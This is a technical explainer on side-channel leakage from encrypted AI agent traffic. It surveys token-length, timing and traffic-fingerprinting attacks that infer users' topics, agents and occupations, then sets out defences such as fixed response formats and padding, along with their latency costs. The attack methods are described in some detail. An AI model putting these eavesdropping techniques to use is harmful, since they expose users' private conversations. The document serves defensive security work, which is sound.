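# Output sanitisation and regularised streaming against side-channel leakage from AI agents, and their latency costs

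## What an AI agent reveals through the shape and timing of its output

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and using their results to finish a task. People use agents for web research and programming, and to handle customer records and private correspondence. The agent's answers usually reach them over the internet in encrypted form. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the answers, but it does not hide how many bytes are sent or when, and both depend on what the agent is writing and doing. Security researchers call this a side channel, meaning that information leaks through a by-product of the system's work, such as the size or timing of its output.

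Two groups of defences address side-channel leakage. Output sanitisation changes or removes parts of an agent's output before it leaves the system. Regularised streaming changes the size and timing of the pieces in which the output is sent, so that they depend less on the content. Both add delay, use more bandwidth or remove some detail from the answer, and much of the practical difficulty is deciding how much of each to accept.

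### How an agent produces its output

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word ("tokenize", for instance, may split into "token" and "ize"). The model must produce each token before it can compute the next, so a long answer takes a noticeable time. Most providers therefore stream the answer, sending it in chunks of one or more tokens as soon as the model produces them, so the user can start reading before the answer is complete. Two waits largely determine how fast the service feels. The time to first token is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first chunk, and the inter-token gap is the time between one token and the next.

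An AI agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a web search or a database query, the software runs the tool and adds the data it returns, the tool result, to the text the model processes next. The cycle then repeats. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of network recordings matched to agents' own logs, describes a typical question-answering run in which the agent searches the web, downloads a page, searches again and then writes its answer.

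### Why encryption leaves length and timing visible

TLS (Transport Layer Security), which also protects ordinary web browsing, encrypts this traffic. Its current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), describes a channel meant to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery. The sender cuts the data into records, encrypts each one, and adds a short header that gives the record's length unencrypted. The encrypted part is as long as the original data plus a small overhead, so a longer word makes a longer record. The sender can add padding, meaningless bytes that hide the true length, but this is optional. In a draft of the same standard, the IETF (2024), which maintains the internet's protocols, stated that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". TLS does not even out timing either, so if the server hands over a token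 the moment it is ready, a packet leaves at that moment.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows the leak in a packet capture. Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that runs network and AI services, asked a streaming model about Portugal and recorded the encrypted packets. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried "Port", and the next was 93 bytes long and carried "ug". Subtracting the letters leaves 91 bytes in each packet, which is the size of the fixed wrapping around each token. An observer who knows this size can subtract it from every packet to get the length of every token in the answer. The observer needs a service that streams and a place to watch the traffic, such as the same network or the user's internet provider.

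### From token lengths to text

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, turned these lengths back into sentences. Many of the services they examined resent the whole answer so far with each new token, so the length of token *i* was simply the size of message *i* minus the size of the message before it:

*tᵢ* = |*mᵢ*| − |*mᵢ₋₁*|

The token lengths of "I need more details about your rash." are 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word. On its own, such a list fits a very large number of sentences. Even "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun in one gap and a five-letter noun in the other, has nearly 800,000 completions. In an account from Ben-Gurion University, Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, compared recovering the text to solving a paragraph-long *Wheel of Fortune* puzzle with no letters showing.

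Recovering text from token lengths is tractable because ordinary language is redundant and AI assistants phrase things in predictable ways. The researchers first split each list of lengths wherever a token had length 1, which is almost always punctuation, and merged very short pieces so that each segment was roughly a sentence. They then trained two language models on a public collection of GPT-4 answers. One translated the opening segment's lengths into text, since assistants tend to open with stock phrases, and the other translated each later segment using the previous guess as context.

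The abstract gives 27% of responses accurately reconstructed and the topic correctly inferred for 53%, but the detailed results show that both figures cover only the first segment of each response, measured over 10,000 test answers from GPT-4. The preprint by Weiss and colleagues gave 29% and 55%, and those figures still circulate. For whole answers, the attack recovered the topic in 38% of cases and came close to the original wording in about 9%. A topic counted as correctly inferred when a similarity score between the guess and the true text exceeded 0.5, a threshold the researchers set after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences gave away the original's subject.

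The attack's success also depends heavily on conditions. On recorded traffic from real services, first-segment success ran from about 18% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, to 53% on its marketplace of custom assistants. It fell from 53% to 28% when the conversations covered subjects missing from the training data. Engineers at Cloudflare reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied widely with other prompts and models, and they pointed out that an eavesdropper cannot check a guess. The attack is therefore unreliable for reading any single conversation, but across thousands of them it seriously leaks who is asking about what. Most of the vendors that the researchers contacted changed their systems within a month, and Cloudflare did so by adding random padding.

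### From timing to topics

Even when token lengths are hidden, the timing of tokens can reveal information about the text. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) exploited the methods that providers use to make models faster. One is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The system outputs the drafted tokens together up to the first mismatch with what the large model would have written, then discards the rest of the draft and continues from there. Predictable text therefore streams faster than surprising text. Carlini and Nasr found that the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, twice as fast as hard ones, while the June 2023 release of GPT-4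 showed no difference.

The attacker sends the service many requests of known content, records the gaps between packets, and fits a statistical model to each type of request. The attacker then assigns a victim's traffic to the type whose model fits it best. This attack used timing alone in both of the following tests. On open-source systems, it distinguished medical questions from coding questions with 89.5% to 99.8% success over a conversation of several turns, depending on the speed-up method. On OpenAI's API, it distinguished a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers with 94.7% accuracy for GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable model tested there.

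Other parts of the study needed packet sizes as well as timing. Against Claude 3 Opus, timing alone succeeded only 60% of the time on a two-way choice, because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. Packet sizes showed how many tokens each packet held, and correcting for this raised accuracy to 100%. On the ChatGPT website, a classifier using both sizes and timing told medical from programming questions about 80% of the time and picked the right language out of ten in just under half of cases. A defence that blurs one signal may therefore leave enough information in the other to defeat it.

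These were mostly choices between two known options, which is much easier than working out what a stranger is discussing. The timing signatures can also go out of date. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model, though classifiers for Claude kept working throughout.

Turning off streaming does not prevent this leakage either. A model spends roughly the same time on each token, so total response time grows in proportion to the length of the answer. When a model classifies a text and explains its choice, the explanations tend to be longer for some categories than for others. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this to infer the category by timing complete responses from GPT-4o over the internet. They succeeded 74.7% of the time, assuming the attacker already knew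 the user's task.

Work on these attacks continued after the 2024 fixes. *Whisper Leak* (2025) inferred topics from packet sizes combined with timing, even for providers that group tokens. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (abstract in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*) showed that the pattern of successful and failed drafts can identify, with over 75% accuracy, which of 50 known prompts a user sent.

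### What agents add to chatbots

A chatbot's reply is a fairly even stream. An agent's traffic has a plot. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and cloud-based agents and found that different activities look different on the wire:

- A web search produced one burst during retrieval and another during the summary.
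- Drawing a diagram through a slow outside service produced some text, a single call and then a long silence.
- Image generation began with a written description, paused, and ended in a large burst as the picture travelled.
- Plain conversation without tools gave a relatively uniform flow.

The pauses and bursts carry information because each tool has its own typical delay and each kind of result has its own typical size. Work on token lengths and timing shows that this metadata reveals more about ordinary chatbot conversations than their length or frequency, although the same researchers held that it reveals little else. But they are right that agents also expose their sequence of actions. In their example, a person who regularly uses a disease-diagnosis agent may well be a doctor, and an eavesdropper can infer this without recovering a word of any answer.

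How much an agent's traffic reveals depends on where the agent runs. Li and colleagues captured traffic on the machine hosting the agent and saw bursts near the start of each step. With the coding agent Claude Code, a web search produced mostly traffic to the model provider, because the provider's servers ran the search. Fetching a page added an address lookup and a direct download from the site. Observers can use such patterns to identify the agent's task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues did this even for teams of cooperating agents.

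Agents also include tool results in their answers. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent looks up a patient and gets back the full record when it needed only a free appointment. If the reply repeats part of that record, its reader learns things they had no reason to know. Each repeated line also makes the reply longer, so an eavesdropper who can't read it could still tell a patient with a long history from one with a short history, or a successful lookup from a brief error message.

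### Side-channel leaks and content leaks

The clinic example contains two failures. A content leak puts private information in the message, where anyone entitled to read the message can find it. A side-channel leak reveals private information to someone who can see only the message's outward features. Encryption doesn't prevent a content leak, because the intended recipient decrypts the text. Padding doesn't either, because it leaves the private information, such as a password, in the message.

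*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) distinguishes attacks that trick an agent into sending out private data, for instance inside a web address or a tool request, from leaks through an agent's ordinary behaviour on the web. In the second case, the agent does what the user asked and transmits nothing secret, but its legitimate actions reveal private context. For example, an agent that visits several oncology clinics' booking pages discloses something about its user to anyone who can see the list of sites. According to the paper, existing agent defences largely overlook such leaks.

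Builders need one programme for both content leaks and side-channel leaks because their causes and remedies overlap. Carelessly copying a tool result into an answer can expose its text to the recipient and a revealing length to anyone watching the network. A remedy for one kind of leak can also create the other. If a filter cuts off an answer when it finds a secret, the recipient never sees the secret, but an eavesdropper may notice that the stream stopped abruptly. Testing only the filter's text output would miss this second leak.

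Four defences address most of these leaks. Standard response formats, padded to common sizes, reduce what an answer's overall shape and length reveal. Stripping tool results and intermediate steps from the output reduces content leaks and removes some of the variation in length that an eavesdropper could measure. Regularised streaming reduces what chunk sizes and inter-token gaps reveal, by padding chunks, by batching (holding several tokens and sending them together) or by sending equal-sized chunks at equal intervals. Output guardrails inspect the text for remaining content leaks and can redact or stop it.

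## Deciding who can observe the agent and measuring what they learn

Each defence against leakage works against some observers but does little against others. Padding hides a chunk's length from someone watching the network, but the user's software decrypts the chunk and removes the padding. Filtering a password out of the answer keeps it from the user, but does not hide the websites the agent visited. So before choosing a defence, a builder has to decide who might be watching, measure how much they can learn, and record how fast the agent runs with no defence. Without those two measurements, nobody can tell whether a later change reduced the leakage or how much it slowed the agent.

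### Four kinds of observer

| Observer | What they can see | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper, such as a Wi-Fi operator, internet provider or government | Size, direction and timing of packets, and often the names of the sites contacted | The text of prompts, answers and web pages |
| End user or API client (a program that calls the agent directly) | The decrypted answer, the contents and arrival time of each chunk, and any tool results in it | Steps and data that the server keeps to itself |
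| Another customer on the same servers | How quickly the servers answer that customer's own requests | Other customers' traffic |
| Website that the agent visits | The pages requested, their order and timing, and often clicks and scrolling | The user's prompt and the agent's visits to other sites |

If the agent runs in the cloud, someone on the user's network sees mainly its conversation with the user. If it runs on the user's own computer, they see its requests to the model provider and to every website it opens. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company laptops, describes gaps in this view. Many AI services share a content-delivery network, a set of servers that carries traffic for unrelated companies, and the network does not show which program opened a connection. A model that runs entirely on the laptop produces no outside traffic.

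An employer can fill some of these gaps with software on the laptop. Canale and Soulis built a detector that runs every hour and matches running programs to known AI services, without reading prompts or answers. Its coverage is far from complete, and a single scan caught an intermittently active agent only about one time in three. Still, padding and pacing an encrypted stream do not hide an agent from software on the same machine.

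A hostile client can send thousands of requests and time every chunk precisely, but end users and API clients are easy to overlook as observers because they are meant to receive the answer. Other customers can observe much less, mostly through the prompt cache, which stores computation so that a server can respond faster to prompts with a repeated opening. A quick reply can therefore reveal that someone else recently sent similar text.

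### Finding one topic in encrypted traffic

Network eavesdroppers have received the most study. In *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers posed as an eavesdropper trying to identify users who ask about one sensitive subject, whether money laundering is legal. They had a language model write 100 phrasings of the question and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They also inserted extra spaces at random to make every prompt unique, so that caching would not distort the timing. They kept only the record sizes and the time between records from each encrypted response.

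They then trained three classifiers on these sequences: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order; and a version of the language model BERT that received sizes and gaps as if they were words. The researchers held back 20 of the 100 phrasings to test the classifiers on wording that was not in the training data. They repeated this with five random splits and took the median.

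Their score was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the target topic, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. Flagging more conversations usually raises recall and lowers precision, and AUPRC sums up that trade-off, with 100% as a perfect score. Random guessing scores about the share of targets in the test data, and targets made up 46% of all the conversations collected for each model.

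The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models and above 98% on 12 of them. (The text of the paper puts all 17 above 98%, but its table does not.) The lowest score was 71.2%, on Amazon's Nova Lite. These six models show how much the source of the leak varied:

| Model and host | Best score, sizes only | Best score, timing only | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 100.0% |
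| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

Mistral Large leaked nearly everything through record sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent roughly 18 tokens at a time, and timing alone revealed almost as much as timing and sizes together, so hiding the sizes would have achieved little. Claude 3 Haiku leaked moderately through each signal and much more through the two combined. GPT-4o mini scored differently on OpenAI's servers and Microsoft's, so a published score for a model is a poor substitute for measuring the service that delivers it.

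The researchers also found that changing the model's temperature, which controls how varied its wording is, made no statistically significant difference to the attack. On a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, all three of the attacker's classifiers kept improving as the training set grew.

Some features of the design make the attack look more effective than it is. The experiment covered one narrow question and compared it with random Quora questions, which are easy to tell apart from it because few would draw an answer that looks like a short legal explanation. Separating money laundering from tax evasion would be a harder test. The "best" column reports the highest score among nine combinations of classifier and signal, which the researchers selected after seeing the results. They also collected their data before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft changed their services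 between August and October 2025, so the scores do not describe those services today.

### What a high score means when targets are rare

Nearly half of the conversations in that data set were about the target topic. On a real network, almost none would be. The researchers therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target. If *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then:

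precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 *f*)

Suppose an eavesdropper monitors a million ordinary conversations and 100 about the target topic, using a classifier with a recall of 0.2. The classifier finds 20 of the 100 target conversations. If its false-positive rate is 0.0001, it also flags 100 ordinary conversations, so its precision is 20 out of 120, or about 17%. If the rate is 0.00001, it flags 10 ordinary conversations and precision rises to about 67%. On a balanced test set, precision would be almost perfect at either rate.

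*Whisper Leak* projects 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall for 17 models. That requires a false-positive rate of essentially zero, which the test set was probably too small to show. The paper does not state how many ordinary conversations it held back for testing, but its projections strongly suggest about 2,343, a fifth of the 11,716 collected. Four models drop from 100% precision at 20% recall to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what the formula gives if the classifier misclassifies one of 2,343 ordinary conversations. A projection of 100% therefore seems to mean no mistakes in about 2,300 ordinary conversations.

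Finding no false positives in 2,343 ordinary conversations is weak evidence that the false-positive rate is very low. When an event does not occur in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The false-positive rate could therefore be as high as 0.0013, and precision at a recall of 0.2 could be as low as 1.5%. Even if the test set had included all 11,716 ordinary conversations and produced no false positives, precision could have been as low as 7%. Showing that the rate is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 ordinary conversations without a false positive. The researchers advise reading the projections conservatively.

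The leak can still do harm. At 17% precision, a flagged user has about a one-in-six chance of having asked about the topic, compared with about one in 10,000 for a user picked at random. That may be good enough for a government that can easily follow up or watch the same person for months. Builders should report the false-positive rate and the number of ordinary conversations used to measure it, and should read "100% precision" as meaning only that no false positives appeared in a test of that size.

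### Identifying the agent, the model and the task

An eavesdropper may care less about the topic of one answer than about which agent a person uses. Zhang and colleagues developed AgentPrint, an attack that identifies the agent from its traffic patterns. They chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are custom assistants built on OpenAI's platform. For each one, they wrote about 150 prompts that would trigger its main function and recorded the traffic as an automated browser sent them, making 7,311 recordings in all. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes travelling each way in each slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

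The network identified the right agent with an F1 score of 0.866, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. This score used all the browser's traffic, including material from outside sites that an agent linked to. Using only the connection to OpenAI gave 0.824. Adding traffic from 166 agents outside the attacker's list lowered the scores slightly, to 0.848 and 0.812. Zhang and colleagues also tried to recognise what kind of thing an agent was doing, such as making an image or calling an outside service. They report an F1 of 0.924 in the main text but 88.9% in an appendix, for what appears to be the same five-way test, so the safest reading is around 90%.

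The team then used the list of agents a person uses to guess their occupation from 12 broad groups. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations. Picking three groups at random would succeed 25% of the time. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people, but they reported their own preferences among agents, and the researchers did not track their traffic over weeks. The occupation result therefore shows what an eavesdropper could learn from a list of agents if they were able to compile one. Guesses improved as more agents appeared in a person's history. They also improved almost in step with the accuracy of agent identification, so a defence that makes agents harder to identify should also make occupations harder to guess.

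Some test conditions favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues left out agents that never use tools, discarded short text-only replies, and assumed that a person talks to one agent at a time.

Pouryousef and colleagues published a larger and more systematic benchmark in September 2026. It contains 60,000 conversations, produced by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 open models running on the researchers' own server. A classifier correctly identified the responding model about 96% of the time. The most informative measurements were of bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. The classifier reached 94% accuracy with burst measurements alone, compared with 67% with timing measurements alone.

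Identifying the type of request was harder. Using only the response traffic, the classifier chose correctly among six categories, such as summarising, coding and mathematics, 67.4% of the time (the abstract gives 76.7%), against 16.7% for guessing. Using only the size of the user's request, it reached 51.7%, largely because a request to summarise a text includes the text. Defences that act on the agent's output don't hide the request's size, so a builder who wants to hide the type of task also has to consider the size of incoming requests.

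The benchmark also contains 2,838 runs in which teams of two to five agents worked together on 10 types of task, though the description of the method gives 3,970 usable runs. A classifier identified the type of task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model about 86% of the time, or up to 90.7% according to the abstract. When the researchers removed every measurement based on size, accuracy was still 54% to 59%, against 10% for guessing, which roughly indicates how much would still leak under perfect padding. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team coordinated. These results come from clean conditions, since every agent used the same small model and the researchers captured the team's traffic inside their own machine, without internet noise.

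Pouryousef and colleagues then tested whether rewording prompts would make the classifier less accurate. They added instructions before and after each prompt without changing its meaning, and the classifier's accuracy at naming the model fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Varying the temperature had a smaller effect, with accuracy between 75% and 88.8%. Rewording seems easy to apply as a defence, but the classifier had learned from the original prompts and settings, and an attacker who knew about the rewording could train on reworded prompts instead. The test also covered only which model was answering, so it did not show that rewording hides what the user asked.

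### Leaks through the websites an agent visits

All of these attacks use the traffic between the agent and its user or model. An agent that browses the web also leaks information through the sites it contacts. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that run on the user's own computer, often because the user wants privacy. Such an agent may contact 70 to 140 sites for a single question. An internet provider cannot read the pages, but it can usually see each site's name, because the computer looks up the site's address and then gives the name at the start of the encrypted connection.

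The researchers gave a general-purpose language model five examples of site lists paired with the prompts behind them, then asked it to guess the prompt behind a new list. GPT-4 scored how closely each guess matched the original, from 0 to 1. The guesses scored 0.77 for expressing the same goal and about 0.74 for calling on the same kind of source, but only 0.52 for matching the specific subject, so the attack recovers the gist of a request and much less of the detail. Guesses scored 0.35 for the goal even when the attacker had only 2% of the sites, so a score of 0.77 does not mean that the attack recovered 77% of prompts.

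From a week of simulated browsing, the attack closely inferred 12 to 14 of 32 personal traits for most of the synthetic profiles, and up to 19 for some. The researchers had deliberately worked some of the traits into the prompts. Traits they left out were harder to infer, though the attack still partly inferred many of them.

Jeong and colleagues tested two defences, which together reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29%. One runs decoy prompts alongside the real one, so that the provider sees a mixture of sites. One decoy cut the attacker's score for matching the goal from 0.77 to 0.61, and five cut it to 0.57. Each decoy is another full run of the agent, and the researchers only partly measured the extra cost and delay. Oddly, shuffling the real and decoy visits into a completely random order helped the attacker, raising the score with five decoys from 0.57 to 0.65.

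The other defence is to use fewer revealing sites and rely instead on large general ones such as Wikipedia or on what the model already knows. This looks like the better trade-off. Cutting the sites to a tenth lowered the score for the goal to 0.61 and left the quality rating of the agent's reports almost unchanged, at 8.54 against 8.55. Quality slipped once the share fell to 5%. The researchers concluded that only network-level protection, such as a VPN (which routes all traffic through an intermediary), is robust. A VPN hides the site names from the internet provider, but the VPN company can then see them.

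Results like these may not carry over to other kinds of question. When *Actions Speak Louder than Words* reran this attack and AgentPrint on different material, most of the scores were lower.

Websites can also learn which model is driving a browsing agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing while 14 models carried out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, then trained a classifier to identify the model from these records. Its F1 score reached 0.96 for the easiest model to identify on one set of tasks and averaged 0.75 across all four sets, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The average was only 0.27 after 10 recorded events but rose to 0.72 after 100. A classifier trained on one harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into clicks, did little better than guessing on another, though training on both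 restored most of the accuracy. A site that knows which model is visiting can choose manipulative text that is known to work on it.

Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between the agent's actions. The classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, because much of the fingerprint was in their timing. Accuracy largely recovered when they retrained the classifier on delayed recordings, because it learned to rely on where the agent clicked and which keys it used. Giving every model the same fixed browsing instructions failed in the same way. On one shopping task the score fell from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining brought it to 0.96. A defence offers little lasting protection if it fails against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and retrains against it.

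A site's operator can learn about the user as well as the model. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, the operator worked out much of what users had asked from the links their agents followed, and four existing agent defences barely reduced the leak.

Padding, pacing and filtering the agent's answer cannot prevent these leaks. A website receives the agent's requests but not its answer, and an internet provider can read a site's name even if the agent pads its reply to the user. To protect the user, the agent has to change how it browses. The most effective defence in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* was to fetch a fixed number of pages without using the user's private information, then choose among them locally. This cut the attacker's success by more than half.

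### Recording the leakage baseline

The weaknesses of these studies suggest that a useful test on a real agent should target a specific secret that matters to the product, such as whether a customer lookup found a record, rather than "leakage" in general.

- Capture traffic where the observer would actually sit. A recording made inside the server misses the network noise that an eavesdropper has to cope with, and it can also miss how the network merges or splits chunks.
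- Put every repeat and rewording of a prompt on the same side of the line between training and test data. Otherwise the classifier can score well by recognising prompts it has already met.
- Include ordinary conversations that closely resemble the target ones. A clinic's agent should have to separate a cancer referral from a physiotherapy referral, because separating it from a question about the weather is too easy.
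- Train classifiers on sizes alone, on timing alone and on both. The gap between the scores shows which kind of defence is worth trying.
- Report recall at a stated false-positive rate, along with the number of ordinary conversations in the test.
- Keep the recordings, and note the model, the host, the harness and the date. As with Carlini and Nasr's GPT-3.5 classifier, a later drop in the attack's success may come from a change at the provider and owe nothing to the defence.

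The classifier needs to be trained again on the new traffic after each change to the system. Testing the old classifier on padded traffic mostly shows that the traffic looks different, which would be true after any change.

### Recording the delay baseline

The same runs can also provide the delay measurements. The log should include total task time as well as the time to first token and the inter-token gap. Total task time is measured from the user's request to the last chunk of the final answer, including every model call and tool call in between.

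Total task time matters more for agents than for chatbots because delays add up across calls. If a defence adds 0.3 seconds to each model call, a chatbot user waits an extra 0.3 seconds, but an agent that makes 20 calls in sequence takes 6 seconds longer. If the intermediate calls stay inside the operator's network, where no outside eavesdropper can see them, the operator may need to protect only the final answer, which would reduce the added delay.

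For each measure, the log should record the median and the 95th percentile, the value that only the slowest 5% of cases exceed. A defence can leave the median unchanged and still greatly delay the slowest cases, for example by waiting for a full batch of tokens when the model is already running slowly. Averages hide these delays because they combine a few very long waits with many short ones.

Once a server groups tokens, the user's software receives chunks and can't measure the gaps between individual tokens, so the server should log when the model produced each token and the client should log when each chunk arrived. Comparing the two logs separates the delay caused by the network and the defence from the delay caused by the model. Pouryousef and colleagues measured median gaps between response packets of about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. At those speeds, holding text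 back for 100 milliseconds delays it by the equivalent of two to five packets. Users would barely notice this once, but would find it more annoying if it happened throughout a long answer.

For fair comparisons, the log should also record whether each prompt's opening text was already cached, because caching speeds up the first token regardless of the defence. It should count the bytes sent too, so that the extra traffic from padding and decoy packets can be reported alongside the added latency.

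## Giving every response the same format and size

With a baseline recorded, the builder can start on the response format, which can leak whatever wording the model chooses. Suppose a clinic's scheduling agent replies to other software in JSON, a common text format made of named fields. If nobody planned the format with leaks in mind, the replies might look like this:

| Outcome of the lookup | Reply | Bytes |
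|---|---|---|
| Appointment found | `{"appointment":"2026-12-14 09:30"}` | 34 |
| No appointment | `{"appointment":null}` | 20 |
| Request refused | `{"refusal":"Not permitted"}` | 27 |
| Lookup failed | `{"error":"Timeout"}` | 19 |

Encryption does not hide these differences in length, so an eavesdropper who knows the format can tell from a reply's size how the lookup turned out.

### One structure for every outcome

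The remedy is to give all four replies the same fields in the same order: a status code of fixed length, a text field and a padding field, as in `{"status":"01","text":"...","pad":"..."}`. The server fills in the padding last, adding enough to bring the whole reply to a set size, say 128 bytes. It must count bytes, not characters, because an accented letter usually takes two bytes, most emoji take four or more, and a line break in JSON takes two.

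The user's software still sees the status and the text, so this hides the outcome only from someone watching the network. If the outcome must also be hidden from the user, the wording has to match too. An agent that answers one query with "no such patient" and another with "you may not view this patient" reveals that the second patient exists. Answering both with "no record available" avoids this, but makes it harder for users to tell when they have mistyped a name.

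Fields that appear only sometimes cause the same problem, and model providers' formats have several. In OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events*, the published format for streamed answers, a chunk may carry a refusal, a tool call, token counts or moderation results. A chunk near the end gives the reason the model stopped, which is `stop` for a natural ending and `content_filter` if a filter removed something. The second value is ten bytes longer and the chunk usually holds little else, so an eavesdropper on an unpadded stream could notice that content had been filtered.

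An agent built on such an API can easily pass the provider's whole response on to its own users. The sample response in OpenAI's *Create chat completion* includes counts of prompt, cached and reasoning tokens, from which a user could estimate the length of the agent's private instructions and see whether the start of the prompt was already cached. Building each reply from a short list of permitted fields is safer than deleting those known to leak information, because a provider may add new fields at any time. Clients who pay by the token need a count, but the operator can report it on a separate billing page. The operator can also omit tool names unless the client has to run the tool itself.

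OpenAI also offers Structured Outputs, a setting that makes the model's answer match a format the developer supplies. This fixes the fields but not the length of the text inside them, so the reply still needs padding.

### Random, rounded and constant padding

Padding schemes differ in how many bytes they add. Random padding adds a random number of bytes to each chunk, between zero and some maximum. Rounding up adds just enough to reach the next of a few fixed sizes, such as 64, 128 or 256 bytes. Constant padding brings every chunk to the same size, which has to be large enough for the biggest chunk.

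Random padding is the easiest to add, but an attacker can cancel it out by averaging over many replies. Suppose the clinic's agent sends 50 bytes for "not found" and 60 bytes for "found", and adds a random number of bytes from 0 to 48 to each. The padded replies are then 50 to 98 bytes long for "not found" and 60 to 108 for "found". These ranges mostly overlap, so an attacker who sees one reply has only about a 60% chance of guessing correctly. Even so, one "found" reply in five is longer than 98 bytes, which identifies it immediately.

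Now suppose the user's software repeats the same lookup 50 times while it waits for an appointment to come free. The standard deviation of the padding, which measures its typical spread, is

σ = √(48 × 50 / 12) ≈ 14.1 bytes

The average length of *n* replies has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, which is 2 bytes when *n* is 50. The averages therefore cluster around 74 bytes for "not found" and 84 for "found". An attacker who guesses "found" when the average is above 79 bytes, and "not found" otherwise, will be right more than 99% of the time.

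The same thing happens inside a single long answer, because each chunk gets a fresh random amount of padding. An answer of 400 chunks receives 9,600 bytes of padding on average, with a standard deviation of about 283 bytes, or 3%, so its total padded size still closely follows the number of chunks.

Rounding up avoids this problem because replies of 50 and 60 bytes both become 64 bytes every time, so an attacker learns no more from 50 replies than from one. It also adds fewer bytes here, 14 and 4 compared with an average of 24 for random padding. However, if "found" replies were 70 bytes long, they would round up to 128, and an attacker could identify them from a single reply. The builder should therefore use the baseline recordings to choose sizes so that replies round up to the same size whatever the secret is.

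With *k* possible sizes, the length of one reply can leak at most log₂ *k* bits. Four sizes allow up to 2 bits per reply, or 20 bits over ten replies, so an agent that sends many replies needs fewer sizes to keep the total leakage low.

### How padding performed in tests

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested random and constant padding against their attack on speculative decoding. The attack uses packet sizes to track how many drafted tokens the large model accepts, and so to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user asked. The researchers trained a classifier on 20 recordings of each question and tested it on 250 new recordings. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

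| System, and where its drafts come from | No padding | Random, up to 6 bytes | Random, up to 24 bytes | Random, up to 48 bytes | Constant, 1,024 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST: a store of past conversations | 100% | 90.4% | 48% | 27.2% | 2% |
| LADE: word sequences it has already produced | 65.6% | 25.6% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| BiLD: a smaller model | 49.2% | 26.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2% |

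Random padding of up to 48 bytes nearly defeated the attack on LADE and BiLD but not on REST. When all 50 questions began "What are the symptoms of", the attack on REST still succeeded 34.4% of the time. Wei and colleagues found that REST's drafts succeed more often and in a more stable pattern, which gives the classifier a stronger signal. The test covered small models and a closed list of questions, so these accuracies would not carry over to open-ended chat. The results do show that a maximum padding size that protects one system may not protect another.

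Constant padding brought the attack down to chance, or within a point or two of it. The researchers padded the text in each packet from an average of about 4.5 bytes to 1,024 bytes, a 230-fold increase. They chose 1,024 bytes to fit systems that can send up to 128 tokens at once. They present the increase as a worst case, and it excludes the fixed wrapping around the text.

The increase is much smaller when measured on whole packets. The packet that carried "Port" in Cloudflare's capture was 95 bytes, of which 91 were wrapping. It would grow to 1,115 bytes, about 12 times as large, and an answer of 500 such packets would grow from 48 kilobytes to 558. Random padding of up to 48 bytes per packet would add about 25% on average.

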